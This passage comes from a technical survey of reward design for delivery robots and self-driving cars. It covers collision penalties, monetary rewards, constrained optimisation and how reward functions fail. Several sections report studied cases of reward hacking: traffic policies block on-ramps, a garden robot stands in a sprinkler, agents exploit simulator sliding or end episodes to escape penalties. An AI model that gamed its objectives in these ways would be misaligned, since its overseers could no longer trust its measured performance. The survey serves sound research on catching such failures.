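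Near-miss penalties accumulate over time, so they can encourage a robot to hurry past people. Suppose the delivery robot loses 1 point for every second it spends within 1 m of a person, and it passes someone standing 60 cm to the side of its path. It travels 1.6 m while within 1 m of them, losing 1.6 points at 1 m/s and 3.2 points at 0.5 m/s. Multiplying the penalty by the square of the speed in m/s reverses the incentive, since the robot then loses 1.6 points at 1 m/s and 0.8 at 0.5 m/s.

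These penalties also change how far the robot must travel to offset a collision. If it passes 40 people on each trip at full speed, a delivery is worth 36 points instead of 100. With C = 1,000 and the people evenly spread along the route, offsetting one collision now takes about 28 km of travel instead of 10. With 63 people, a delivery earns less than zero, so the robot scores higher by staying parked even if it never hits anyone. A designer who tuned the penalty on a quiet street might only discover this when the robot runs on a crowded one.

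*LA-RL* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) combines many overlapping penalties for collision risk in its highway-driving reward. It penalises short times to collision with the car ahead, the car ahead in the lane being entered and neighbouring cars to the side. It adds a distance penalty for each of these and another for the nearest vehicle, which may already be one of them. It then scales the reward for each step to between −1 and 1, so the agent can lose at most 1 point on the step when a collision happens, and a few steps of good driving could offset that loss.

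The reward function also multiplies the whole sum by zero when the car leaves the drivable area. As written, this cancels penalties as well as rewards, so a car with a negative reward in dense traffic could raise it to zero by driving off the road. A separate planner in the system restricts the car to actions it classifies as safe, which may hide the fault without removing it.

In *C-STEP*, Daubt and Redder (2026) multiply the reward for progress by a measure of how much room the robot has left to move. At each step, they simulate many sequences of controls over a few moments, discard those that end in a collision and estimate the volume of space the robot can still reach. A drone flying fast towards a wall can reach much less space than one hovering at the same spot. The multiplier is the logarithm of this volume times a constant that sets how cautious the drone should be.

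On 100 simulated maps, a drone trained without the multiplier succeeded 82% of the time, and one with the most cautious setting 99% of the time. The average time to clear the obstacle rose from 6.56 to 7.63 seconds. At a middle setting, the drone spent over 72% less time within 10 cm of an obstacle. But the drone without the multiplier had no near-miss penalty and lost only future reward when a collision ended the episode. The experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer a multiplier to an ordinary penalty, and Daubt and Redder didn't set out to compare them.

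### Using money as a common unit

Points have no meaning outside the reward function, so it's hard to argue whether the penalty for a collision should be 1,000 points or 10,000,000. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money. The return would be the expected change in net profit, summed over everyone the vehicle affects. For outcomes that have no price, such as injuries, designers could use estimates of what people would pay to avoid them.

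Government agencies already put a dollar value on deaths. The value of a statistical life is the amount people would pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying, scaled up to one expected death. If each of 100,000 people would pay $116 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, the value is $11.6 million, the figure the US Department of Transportation used in 2020. Knox and colleagues were surprised that such estimates existed for some driving outcomes, and they knew of no earlier work that trained a self-driving car on a financial reward.

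Suppose a delivery leaves everyone involved $5 better off in total. One point is then worth 5 cents, and demanding 100,000 km per collision means valuing the average collision at $500,000. Members of the public can discuss that figure more easily than 10,000,000 points. Designers can also use money to set different penalties for different collisions. A scraped litter bin might cost $50, or 1,000 points, and a broken hip far more. Abouelazm and colleagues found reward functions that vary the penalty with what the car hits, the damage or the car's speed. They note that damage is very hard to calculate outside a simulator, and that speed at impact gives a more practical estimate of severity.

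A financial reward can still penalize collisions lightly. If one collision in 1,000 killed someone and the rest did no harm, the average collision would cost $11,600. At $5 per delivery, the robot would break even at one collision every 2,320 km, roughly the drunk teenager's collision rate. Counting injuries would raise the penalty, but the calculation would still treat a company's profit and a pedestrian's safety as interchangeable. People may accept that trade for a new road barrier, which protects the drivers who pay for it, but reject it for a robot that makes deliveries to someone else.

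Other outcomes are harder to price. Knox and colleagues give the example of breaking the law, which can lead to fines, time lost in court and possibly prison. Expressing penalties in money seems most useful for showing how the reward function trades one outcome against another, so that people can object to those trade-offs before a company releases the robot.

### Two large driving studies from 2025

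Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trained a simulated car with a much simpler reward function than most of those in the survey. At each step, the car receives

r = RC × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − T

RC is the percentage of the route that the car completes in that step, so a full route earns at most 100 points. Each factor p, between 0 and 1, reduces the reward for progress while the car breaks a softer rule, such as the speed limit. A serious infraction ends the episode, and T is a final penalty of 1 point for a collision or running a red light and 0 for anything else.

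This is almost the delivery robot's reward function with C = 1. A crash halfway returns 49 and staying parked returns 0, so the reward function fails the ordering test. Jaeger and colleagues chose a small T to avoid penalising the car early in training for starting to drive, which is the reason given in the objection above. The main deterrent to crashing is the loss of the rest of the route, and it weakens as the trip goes on. A crash lowers the return by 101 points at the start of the route and by 2 points at 99% of the route.

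They argue that the reward function and the benchmark's driving score have the same optimum, which is to complete the route without an infraction. Real policies fall short of that optimum, so a reward function also has to rank a policy that finishes more routes against one that hits fewer people. The ordering and indifference tests check that ranking.

The car nevertheless drove much better than earlier ones trained by reinforcement learning. Its driving score, which multiplies route completion by a penalty for infractions, was 64, compared with 22 for Roach, a popular earlier system. Its rate of collisions with pedestrians was 0.01 on the benchmark's scale, compared with 0.45 for Roach. Evidently, training can still reduce collisions under a lenient exchange rate when the car can avoid them without giving up much progress. A rule-based planner with extra information about the test scenarios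 did better still, with a score of 73 and half as many collisions with vehicles, but the trained car drove 31% faster on average. Some of the trained car's collisions were other cars hitting it from behind, which the benchmark counts as its fault.

A robot may also fail to move for reasons unrelated to the collision penalty. When Jaeger and colleagues trained Roach with four times as much experience per update, its driving score fell from 34 to 2. On many routes the car did not move, because Roach's reward function rewards good position and heading, and a stationary car has both. It also rewards standing still at a red light, and some policies learned to wait through the green light for the next red one. Fixing the total reward at 100 points removes the incentive to wait.

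In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), researchers at Apple describe Gigaflow, a simulator in which they trained a driving policy through self-play, with the policy driving among copies of itself. The policy covered 1.6 billion km in training and then averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents.

Gigaflow varies the weights in its reward function during training, so a single policy learns to drive in many styles, from cautious to aggressive, and the designers can adjust the weights afterwards. With this technique, called reward conditioning, the team still has to choose C, but can wait until it sees how each value affects the driving. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a benchmark for such policies, adds that reward design partly becomes a search for a good range of weights to train on.

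In the same benchmark, policies trained without reward conditioning were tested both in self-play, among copies of themselves, and in traffic that followed a standard rule-based model. They generalised poorly to the unfamiliar traffic, even after 100 billion steps of experience. The performance gap between the two kinds of traffic was larger when the reward function also covered comfort and lane keeping than when it covered only reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road. A policy that meets a requirement of 100,000 km per collision among copies of itself may therefore fall well short of it among human drivers.

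In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies in a similar way on a detailed map of a real city where they hope to use them. They confirmed that reward conditioning produces the intended variety of driving styles, but their policies did worse than Gigaflow's on two benchmarks. They traced part of the difference to cars that exploited the reward function at traffic lights. The cars also had no incentive to stop at stop signs, and no value of C could have created one, because a car that runs a stop sign without hitting anything incurs no collision penalty.

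## How reward functions go wrong

The missing incentive to stop at stop signs is a case of misspecification, a difference between the reward function and the true objective that changes which behaviour is best. Misspecification is a fault in the reward function, so it exists before any training. Reward hacking occurs only once a policy exploits that fault, scoring well on the proxy reward and badly on the true objective. Knox and colleagues object that the term "reward hacking" unfairly blames the agent for correctly optimising a flawed function.

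### When a proxy reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, over a given set of policies. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of policy π under each. The pair is hackable if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward R₁ and a true reward R₂ form a hackable pair if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable. Giving a delivery robot points for net progress allows this kind of hacking. A robot that always stops just past halfway completes no deliveries, yet it scores higher than one that completes half its deliveries and cancels the rest.

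A reward function can leave something out without being hackable. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy reward gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy and lower on the true reward. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though it is worth 1 point to the owner and they are worth 2.

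The first proxy is safe only if the robot's choice of rooms is fixed. If the robot can also choose at random, the proxy and the true reward become a hackable pair. Always cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. Switching to cleaning the attic half the time and nothing otherwise raises the average proxy score to 0.5 but lowers the average true reward to 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If all the action probabilities can vary a little within the set of policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. (Their abstract mentions only the second possibility.) The proof is short for a robot that may pick a policy at random at the start of an episode. Take a policy that is best under both rewards and one that is worst under both, and let the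 robot use the best with probability λ and the worst otherwise. Under either reward, the return of this mixture rises steadily with λ. Any third policy has the same return as the mixture with λ = α under the proxy and the mixture with λ = β under the true reward. If α and β differ, the mixture with λ halfway between them ranks above the third policy under one reward and below it under the other, so the pair is hackable. In an unhackable pair, α and β are therefore equal for every policy, and both rewards give the same ranking.

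Considering only policies that score close to the best on the proxy doesn't make a useful unhackable proxy possible, because the theorem still applies to that set. A finite set of policies nearly always allows one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition for this, requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. A policy's visit counts are the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state.

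The theorem implies that a designer whose reward function ranks policies even slightly differently from the true objective can't guarantee that every gain in return is harmless. But it doesn't give the probability or size of a loss. A proxy and a true reward count as hackable even if the true returns differ by a trillionth of a point, or if the two disagree only about behaviour that scores badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward. Training is unlikely to find such behaviour. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. Two reward functions can also share the same best policy and still be hackable because they rank worse policies differently.

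Nearly every usable reward function is therefore hackable, so designers can't choose between reward functions by whether they are hackable. Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward only to train a policy in a safe setting, then validating that policy before deployment. This also seems sensible for rewards written by hand.

### Reward hacking relative to a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a definition based on how designers choose proxies. A designer usually has some ordinary behaviour in mind and picks a measure that goes along with the true objective under that behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues represent this behaviour by a reference policy, which they call the base policy. A reward function R̃ counts as a proxy for the true reward R if the two have a positive correlation r over the states and actions that the reference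 policy visits:

r = E[(R̃ − m̃)/σ̃ × (R − m)/σ] > 0

Here m̃ and m are the means of the rewards under the reference policy, and σ̃ and σ are the rewards' standard deviations. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for R̃ has a lower true return than the reference policy. The proxy R̃ is hackable if this is true of an optimal policy under R̃.

In one traffic simulator, a few automated cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true reward is the negative of the total commute time of all vehicles, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary human driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But a policy trained on speed alone makes the automated cars block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while everyone behind them waits. The policy's true return was about −57,400, compared with −2,280 for the reference policy.

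This definition excludes reward functions that were never sensible proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed, and it sets a threshold for failure. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls it less strict than the definition by Skalse and colleagues. However, whether a reward function counts as hacked depends on the reference policy. Suppose the delivery robot's reference policy collides on one trip in 100. A flawed reward function that produces one collision in 200 trips would not count as hacked, even if a sound one would have produced one in 10,000. For a safety-critical robot, the reference policy should meet a standard of driving that people already accept.

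Laidlaw and colleagues also base a remedy on the definition. Because the correlation breaks down in states that the reference policy rarely visits, they subtract a penalty that grows as the new policy's states and actions diverge from those of the reference. The weaker the correlation, the larger the penalty should be. In the traffic simulator, this raised the true return to −1,150, better than the reference policy's. But they report the best result from several penalty strengths, and a designer who can't measure the true reward wouldn't know which strength to use.

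### Outcomes left out or counted twice

When a reward function has no term for an outcome, any slight effect of that outcome on another term determines what the best policy does. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, trained a simulated humanoid robot to walk on rough ground after removing the penalty for twisting its waist. The waist turned to its 45° limit and stayed there for every step. If the rest of the reward keeps improving as the twist increases, only the joint's physical limit stops the movement. The usual training figures did not reveal the problem, because the twisted policy earned more reward than the corrected one (27.4 compared with 25.7) and fell less often (2.8% compared with 5.3%).

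Bora could add a term for the waist because a robot's designer knows how many joints it has, but nobody can list everything on a street that a robot might damage. Suppose the delivery robot loses 0.05 points per second and can save 40 seconds by crossing a newly seeded lawn. It gains 2 points by crossing, because the reward function has no penalty for damaging the lawn, however much the lawn matters to its owner. Skalse and colleagues cite a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) showing that when a proxy covers only some of the things people care about, optimising it can make the true reward arbitrarily low. The theorem assumes that each further gain in one thing is worth less and requires giving up more of the others.

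One proposed remedy is to penalise a policy's overall impact on its surroundings. Knox and colleagues note that this has some of the same risks as a shaping reward. A delivery robot has to move a meal, for example, and a general penalty can't easily separate necessary changes like this from damage.

Counting an outcome twice also distorts the reward. Knox and colleagues give the example of a car with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs. Suppose the delivery robot loses 1,000 points for any collision and another 400 if its shell cracks. It would lose 1,400 points for hitting a steel bollard that cracks the shell, but only 1,000 for hitting a child, which leaves the shell intact. If the robot had to hit one of them, it would score higher by hitting the child. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, damage to other objects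 and damage to the vehicle, then counting vehicle damage only under repairs.

### Wrong weights and faulty measurements

A reward function can include every relevant outcome and still weight them wrongly, as published driving rewards do when they penalise collisions too lightly. Small errors in a weight often don't change the robot's behaviour. If the last 50 m of the delivery route carry a 1% risk of collision, the robot should stop short whenever the collision penalty C is above about 500. It will therefore still stop if the designer sets C to 600 when the right value is 1,000, but will drive into the crowd if C is set to 400.

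The shape of a reward term can have the same effect as a wrong weight. Walking robots often receive a reward of exp(−e²/σ²) for matching a commanded speed, where e is the error in speed. Bora points out that this curve is almost flat near its peak. With σ = 0.5 m/s, a robot told to stand still loses only 0.16% of the reward by drifting at 0.02 m/s, and 15% at 0.2 m/s. Stepping slightly forward makes balancing easier, and the humanoid crept forward whenever it was told to stand still. Adding a penalty proportional to speed only during those commands cut the drift to 0.01–0.04 m/s.

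The reward function may also receive wrong information. In Laidlaw and colleagues' small simulated test garden, a robot waters tomatoes, and the true reward depends on how many plants are wet. The proxy reward adds a bonus for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appear wet. A policy trained on the proxy averaged a true return of 2.35, compared with 5.86 for the reference policy. Similarly, if the delivery robot's near-miss penalty used its forward camera to measure the distance to pedestrians, the robot could avoid the penalty by turning until nearby people were out of view.

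A sensor can also be accurate but cover too small an area. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) describe a city that monitors traffic speed only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. They simulated a version of this, measuring speed only near a merge point, and found that optimising the measured speed lowered the true reward.

### Ending an episode to escape a charge

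A time penalty can make crashing score higher than waiting when an obstacle blocks the pavement, because a crash stops the penalty from accumulating. If the delivery robot loses 0.05 points per second and the time limit is 2,000 seconds, waiting until the limit loses 100 points, so crashing at once scores higher whenever the collision penalty C is below 100.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) considers an idealised agent that knows its environment and maximises reward perfectly. It proves that the agent seeks certain immediate death if all rewards are negative and bounded, and avoids death if all rewards are zero or more. Death is equivalent to a reward of zero forever, which is better than any sequence of negative rewards.

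Learned reward functions can produce the same problem by accident. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports experiments with a method that learns a reward from demonstrations. When every reward was positive, agents kept going until the time limit and never learned the task. When every reward was negative, agents did well if success was the only way to end an episode, but in tasks with several endings, episodes became shorter and success less frequent. *DERAIL* (2020) includes two tests for this bias, each with three states. In both, the agent can move between two states until time runs out or step into the third and end the episode. Each step earns 1 point in the first test and loses 1 point in the second. A learner biased towards ending episodes does well on the second test and badly on the first, so a designer needs to run both.

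For the delivery robot, one solution is to deduct points for the rest of the time limit when a trip ends in a crash. Every crash then loses 100 points plus the crash penalty C, so crashing immediately scores lower than waiting whenever C is positive. Successful deliveries still lose fewer points if they finish early.

### Exploiting a simulator flaw

Even when the reward function is sound, a policy can exploit an error in the simulator. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, found such an error in Habitat, a simulator for indoor navigation. When a simulated robot hit a wall, it slid along it instead of stopping, and policies learned to use this to cut corners. Habitat also measured the distance travelled in each step as a straight line from start to end, so a slide around an obstacle counted as a path through it. The real robot can't slide this way because its safety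 sensors stop it when it touches a wall.

Kadian and colleagues tested how well the Habitat simulator predicted real performance. They arranged cardboard obstacles in three layouts in a 6.5 by 10 m laboratory room, scanned each layout in 3D and imported the scans into Habitat. They then ran nine navigation models over the same routes in the room and in simulation, for 810 runs in total. For each performance measure, they calculated the correlation between the nine simulated scores and the nine real ones.

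| Measure | Correlation with sliding, as in a 2019 competition | Correlation after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Success weighted by path efficiency | 0.603 | 0.875 |

With sliding, nearly every model succeeded almost every time in simulation, but success rates in the real world varied widely. Turning off sliding and leaving out simulated errors in the robot's movements reduced the number of model pairs that the simulator ranked in the wrong order, by the second measure, from nine to five out of 36.

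The improvement is probably somewhat overstated, because Kadian and colleagues chose the new settings by searching for the highest correlation on the same trials. They also tested only nine models in one room. The correlations show that sliding made simulated tests misleading, but not that it ruined the policies trained with it. In the real room, the three models trained with sliding scored between 0.58 and 0.64 on the second measure, and the six trained without it scored between 0.33 and 0.74. The two groups also differed in the movement errors they trained with, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of sliding.

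Six years later, *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025) found that Habitat still allowed sliding by default. Researchers commonly turn it off, but at least one published method, FGPrompt, had left it on for both training and testing.

### More capable agents and faulty rewards

Pan and colleagues asked in 2022 whether a faulty reward function does more harm when the agent is more capable. They wrote nine faulty reward functions for four simulations: traffic, rules for controlling an epidemic, insulin doses and a video game. They then trained policies using neural networks whose parameter counts varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

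For five of the nine proxies, larger networks led to a lower true reward, and in four of those the drop was abrupt. In one traffic simulation where the proxy was average speed, small networks learned to merge an automated car onto the motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Above a certain size, the networks learned to stop the car on the ramp, which raised the average speed but left its passengers stuck. A team that tested only small networks would have missed this. In some of the simulations, longer training, finer control of the actions or better observations also lowered the true reward.

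Pan and colleagues found that a high correlation between the proxy and the true reward did little to prevent the true reward from falling. In most cases, the two were still positively correlated over the trained policy's trajectories even when the true reward had fallen. The researchers also tried to detect faulty policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector they report did little better than chance on at least one task.

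Pan and colleagues wrote the faults themselves, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real reward functions fail. Their insulin example also depends on whose objective counts as the true one. They treated the patient's health risk as the proxy and the cost of treatment as the true reward for a patient with little money. Laidlaw and colleagues later used the same simulator with health as the true reward and cost in the proxy, and found reward hacking there too, as well as in the traffic and epidemic simulations. A robotics team should recheck its reward function whenever it changes to a larger network or trains for longer, even if the formula is the same.

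### Faults outside the reward function

The humanoid described above was 1.91 m tall and learned to walk, stand and move its upper body over 13,500 rounds of training. Bora also applied the idea of a faulty proxy to other parts of this training and found similar faults in the curriculum, the evaluation statistics and the reference motions.

A curriculum makes a task harder as the robot improves. One curriculum raised the height of a leg lift whenever the average error, over all joints and the whole movement, was below 0.25 radians. The robot kept both feet on the ground, so its hip missed the target by about 1.03 radians (59°). An error of that size in one joint during 30% of the movement adds only about 0.03 radians to an average over ten joints. The curriculum therefore increased the difficulty seven times, as fast as its rules allowed. Bora recommends using the largest error of any moving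 joint instead, and checking directly that the foot has left the ground.

The evaluation error came from a test in which 32 simulated robots started together and received a push at the same moment, so it reached every robot at the same point in its stride. A sideways push of 0.5 m/s knocked over 88% of them, while a push of 2.0 m/s from the same side knocked over 50%. Adding more robots would have made this result more precise without correcting it. When Bora varied the timing, the share of walking robots that fell rose steadily from 3% at 0.5 m/s to 47% at 2.0 m/s, averaged over four directions.

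A reference motion is a movement that a robot is rewarded for copying. In one hand-written reference motion, a leg lift, the robot's centre of mass was 21 cm to the side of its supporting foot, so the robot could not hold the pose without falling. Seven changes to the reward, the starting point and the exploration failed to produce a lift. Bora then tilted the supporting leg by 20°, which brought the centre of mass to within 2 cm of the foot. Replaying the corrected motion without a learned policy kept the other foot off the ground.

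Bora reports a single training run with one robot in simulation, so the study doesn't show how common these faults are. Bora acknowledges that the push test would have given the wrong answer even for an untrained policy, which makes that fault a measurement error rather than reward hacking. Still, someone who checked only the reward function would have missed all three faults.

### Finding the cause of bad behaviour

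A robot with a sound reward function can still behave badly. Training may be incomplete, so the algorithm has not yet found a policy that earns more reward. The policy may also have learned the wrong goal even though the reward function is correct, which is called goal misgeneralisation. For example, if every customer in the simulator has a red door, a robot that looks for red doors earns the full reward there but drives competently to the wrong house on a real street.

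Knox and colleagues suggest a test that separates these causes from a faulty reward. The tester takes a trajectory that contains the bad behaviour, changes it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and compares the returns of the two versions. If the bad trajectory has the higher return, the reward function probably encourages the behaviour. The table shows the results of this test for the delivery robot with C = 80, a time penalty of 0.05 points per second and a limit of 2,000 seconds.

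| Observed behaviour | Return | Corrected behaviour | Return | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes at once into an obstacle blocking the pavement | −80 | Waits until time runs out | −100 | Reward function |
| Crosses a new lawn and delivers 40 seconds early | 52 | Stays on the pavement and delivers | 50 | Reward function |
| Hits a bollard at 500 m | −55 | Goes round it and delivers | 50 | Learned policy |
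| Waits at the wrong door, 100 m short, until time runs out | −10 | Continues to the right door | 50 | Learned policy |

A team can diagnose a faulty delivery robot by running its learned policy again under the training conditions. If the robot still hits bollards, its training is incomplete, and more training or a better algorithm may help. If it delivers reliably in the simulator but goes to the wrong door outside, it has probably learned the wrong goal. If the doors in training were all red, more training with red doors would not correct this, but training with doors of many colours might.

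The test can also expose a simulator flaw if the team calculates the returns both in simulation and on the real robot. For example, a path that slides along a wall may score higher than the proper route in simulation but lower on the real robot, where the same commands leave it stopped against the wall.

A single trajectory can wrongly suggest a fault in the reward function because the robot may have been lucky, so an audit should compare expected returns. If the delivery robot drives across the entrance to a car park without a 3-second stop and hits nothing, it earns 0.15 points more than if it had stopped. Suppose skipping the stop raises the chance of a collision by 1 in 1,000. With a collision penalty of C = 80, this extra risk lowers the expected return by less than 0.15 points, so the reward function encourages the robot to skip the stop. With C = 1,000, it lowers the expected return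 by at least 1 point, so the robot should have learned to stop.

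## Safety as a limit instead of a penalty

In the car park example, whether the robot should stop depended on C, which the designer had to choose in advance. Alternatively, the designer can leave C out of the reward function, count collisions separately, and limit how often they may happen.

For the delivery robot, the cost is 1 on a step with a collision and 0 on every other step. Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π, and J_C(π) its expected total cost. The robot's task is then to

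maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where d is the limit. This is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. (A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a task, with its states, actions, transition probabilities and reward function.) Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, trace the framework to a 1999 book by Altman. A task can have several costs, each with its own limit. With d = 1/100,000, the delivery robot may average at most one collision per 100,000 trips, or roughly 100,000 km.

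### From a limit to a price

A common way to solve this problem is to combine the return and the limit into one formula, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ·(J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ is zero or more. For a fixed policy, we look for the λ that minimizes L. If the policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, and raising λ lowers L without bound. If the policy stays within the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so L is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals J(π). The policy with the highest minimum therefore has the best return among those that stay within the limit.

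For any fixed λ, the term λ·d is the same for every policy, so maximising L means maximising J(π) − λ·J_C(π). This is the robot's original reward function with a collision penalty of λ points. The algorithm trains the policy with the current λ, estimates how often it collides, and then updates λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(J_C(π) − d))

Here η is a step size. While the robot collides more often than the limit allows, the bracketed term is positive and the penalty per collision rises, so further training makes the robot more careful. When it collides less often than that, the penalty falls and the robot can take a little more risk to earn more reward. The penalty settles at the value where the collision rate equals the limit, or at zero if the robot stays within the limit without a penalty.

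Suppose the delivery robot loses 0.05 points per second and can lower its collision rate q only by driving more slowly, which loses it 0.0001/q points per trip. If we ignore the points it loses by not finishing a trip, its best collision rate for a given λ is q = 0.01/√λ. At λ = 10,000, the robot collides once in 10,000 trips, which is ten times the limit. With η = 10¹⁰, the next update raises λ from 10,000 to 910,000, and the robot then collides about once in 95,000 trips. Later updates are much smaller, and λ settles at 1,000,000, where the robot meets the limit and takes 200 seconds longer per trip. If λ had started at 4,000,000, the robot would have collided only once in 200,000 trips, and the first update would have lowered λ by 50,000.

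The designer sets a limit on the collision rate, and the algorithm finds the corresponding penalty, λ. Here λ is a tenth of the 10,000,000 points found by the indifference test for about the same rate. That test finds the penalty at which a robot with this collision rate would do no better than if it stayed parked, whereas λ measures how much return the robot would gain if the designer relaxed the limit slightly.

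### Whether a limit is just another penalty

The algorithm still trains on a penalty, so setting a limit is largely an indirect way of choosing C. On a graph with collision rate on the horizontal axis and return on the vertical axis, each policy is a point. If the robot may pick between two policies at random before each trip, it can also reach every point on the straight line between them. The set of reachable points is therefore convex, and a straight line can touch its upper edge at the limit d without any policy lying above the line. If λ* is the slope of that line, the best policy within the limit also maximises J(π) − λ*·J_C(π). This property, called strong duality, requires at least one policy to be strictly within the limit, and staying parked meets that condition.

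A designer who already knew λ* could therefore use it as C and find the same policy, unless the best policy under the limit has to choose at random. Suppose the robot can take a market street, worth 100 points with two collisions per 100,000 trips, or a detour, worth 90 points with none. Under a limit of one collision per 100,000 trips, the best policy is to toss a coin before each trip, which averages 95 points. No fixed penalty makes this policy better than all others. If the penalty is below 500,000 points per collision, the market street scores higher, and if it is above that, the detour does. At exactly 500,000, the two routes and all mixtures of them tie.

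Nobody knows λ* before training, and a collision rate is much easier to discuss than a number of points. A city council can propose a limit of one collision per 100,000 trips and later compare it with the accident record. According to Packt Hub, when OpenAI released a set of safety tests in 2019, it argued that designers should choose outcomes and leave the trade-offs to the algorithm. The trade-off still exists, but the designer can read it from the multiplier after training. If a point is worth 5 cents, as in the earlier example, a multiplier of 1,000,000 puts the price of a collision at $50,000. A designer who finds that too low can tighten the limit.

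A limit and a penalty also have different effects when conditions change. The table compares them in two cases, one where better sensors cut the extra time needed for careful driving to a quarter, and one where a move to a busier street quadruples it.

| Situation | Fixed penalty of 1,000,000 points | Limit of 1 collision in 100,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| Original street and sensors | 1 in 100,000, 200 seconds slower | 1 in 100,000, 200 seconds slower |
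| Better sensors | 1 in 200,000, 100 seconds slower | 1 in 100,000, 50 seconds slower |
| Busier street | 1 in 50,000, 400 seconds slower | 1 in 100,000, 800 seconds slower |

The limit protects pedestrians better than a penalty does on the busier street, but worse when the sensors improve, because the robot uses the whole improvement to drive faster. A robot within its limit gains nothing by becoming safer still, unlike one for which safety has strict priority over speed. The designer can correct this by keeping a moderate collision penalty in the reward function as well as the limit. The multiplier adapts only during training, so if the street becomes busier after the robot's release, collisions will increase until the team retrains it.

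### Averages, probabilities and every state

A limit on the average collision rate doesn't restrict which trips the collisions happen on. Suppose one trip in 1,000 passes a school at closing time, and the robot hits a child on one in 100 of those trips. If it never hits anything elsewhere, it averages one collision per 100,000 trips and stays within the limit. A separate limit for trips past the school would rule this out, but the designer would have to think of it. Oh and colleagues object more generally that a CMDP can permit rare catastrophes on individual trajectories.

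A designer can instead limit the probability of an event. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) does this by setting the cost to 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise, so that the average cost is a probability. For the delivery robot's collisions, this is the same as limiting the average number per trip, since a trip ends at the first collision. The two limits differ for harms that can last or repeat. An average of one second per trip within 20 cm of a person could mean one second on every trip or 100 seconds on one trip in 100. Only the second pattern would break a rule that no more than one trip in 1,000 may include over five such seconds. Some methods limit the average cost of only the worst trips, a measure called conditional value-at-risk.

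Oh and colleagues go further than either of these and require the robot to stay out of a set of failure states at every step with probability 1. Avoiding actions that cause an immediate collision isn't enough, because the robot may already be past the point where it can avoid one. If the delivery robot drives at 1 m/s and brakes at 0.5 m/s², it needs 1 m to stop. If it is 80 cm from a wall in a passage too narrow to turn in, it will hit the wall whatever it does.

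Reachability analysis finds the states from which a robot can still stay safe. Let h(x) be a safety function that is positive when state x violates a safety condition and negative otherwise. The reachability value V(x) is the highest h the robot will encounter from x onward if it acts as safely as possible and disturbances are as bad as the designer allows for. If V(x) is zero or less, the robot can stay safe. V depends only on the worst moment of a trajectory, whereas a return adds up the rewards along all of it. The analysis needs bounds on the disturbances, such as how fast pedestrians can move. No policy can prevent every contact, because a cyclist, for example, can ride into a parked robot.

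*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a car that must swerve round an obstacle on a slippery road. The paper's function h covers both hitting the obstacle and losing control of the car. Stopping from 15 m/s by braking alone takes about 38 m on the surface used in the study, so a car 30 m from the obstacle has not hit anything but must steer to avoid it. Computing V exactly is impractical for a realistic car, so the paper estimates it from more than 300 avoidance runs by five professional drivers.

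Their cost is zero while V is zero or less and rises to 1 as V increases. They then limit its expected discounted total to 1. Because this is an ordinary limit on the average, the car could briefly leave the estimated safe set without breaking the limit. They compared three versions in simulation, averaging the results for each over ten random seeds.

| Safety cost | Multiplier update | No collision | Reached the target safely |
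|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability value | PID | 100% | 100% |
| Present state only | PID | 100% | 70% |
| Reachability value | Standard | 100% | 90% |

The standard version uses the update given above. A PID controller, a common engineering tool, also accounts for the size of the current violation and whether costs are rising. In training, the standard version's reward dropped sharply early on and varied more. The results favour looking ahead, although with ten seeds the gap between 90% and 100% could easily be chance. They don't show that a limit works better than a penalty, because all three versions used a limit and kept a fixed collision penalty in the reward function.

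Jiang and colleagues then tested the policy on a production car against a conventional planner. The car's peak sideways speed was 0.67 m/s under the policy and 1.24 m/s under the planner in the only such comparison for which they report measurements.

### Learning from rare collisions

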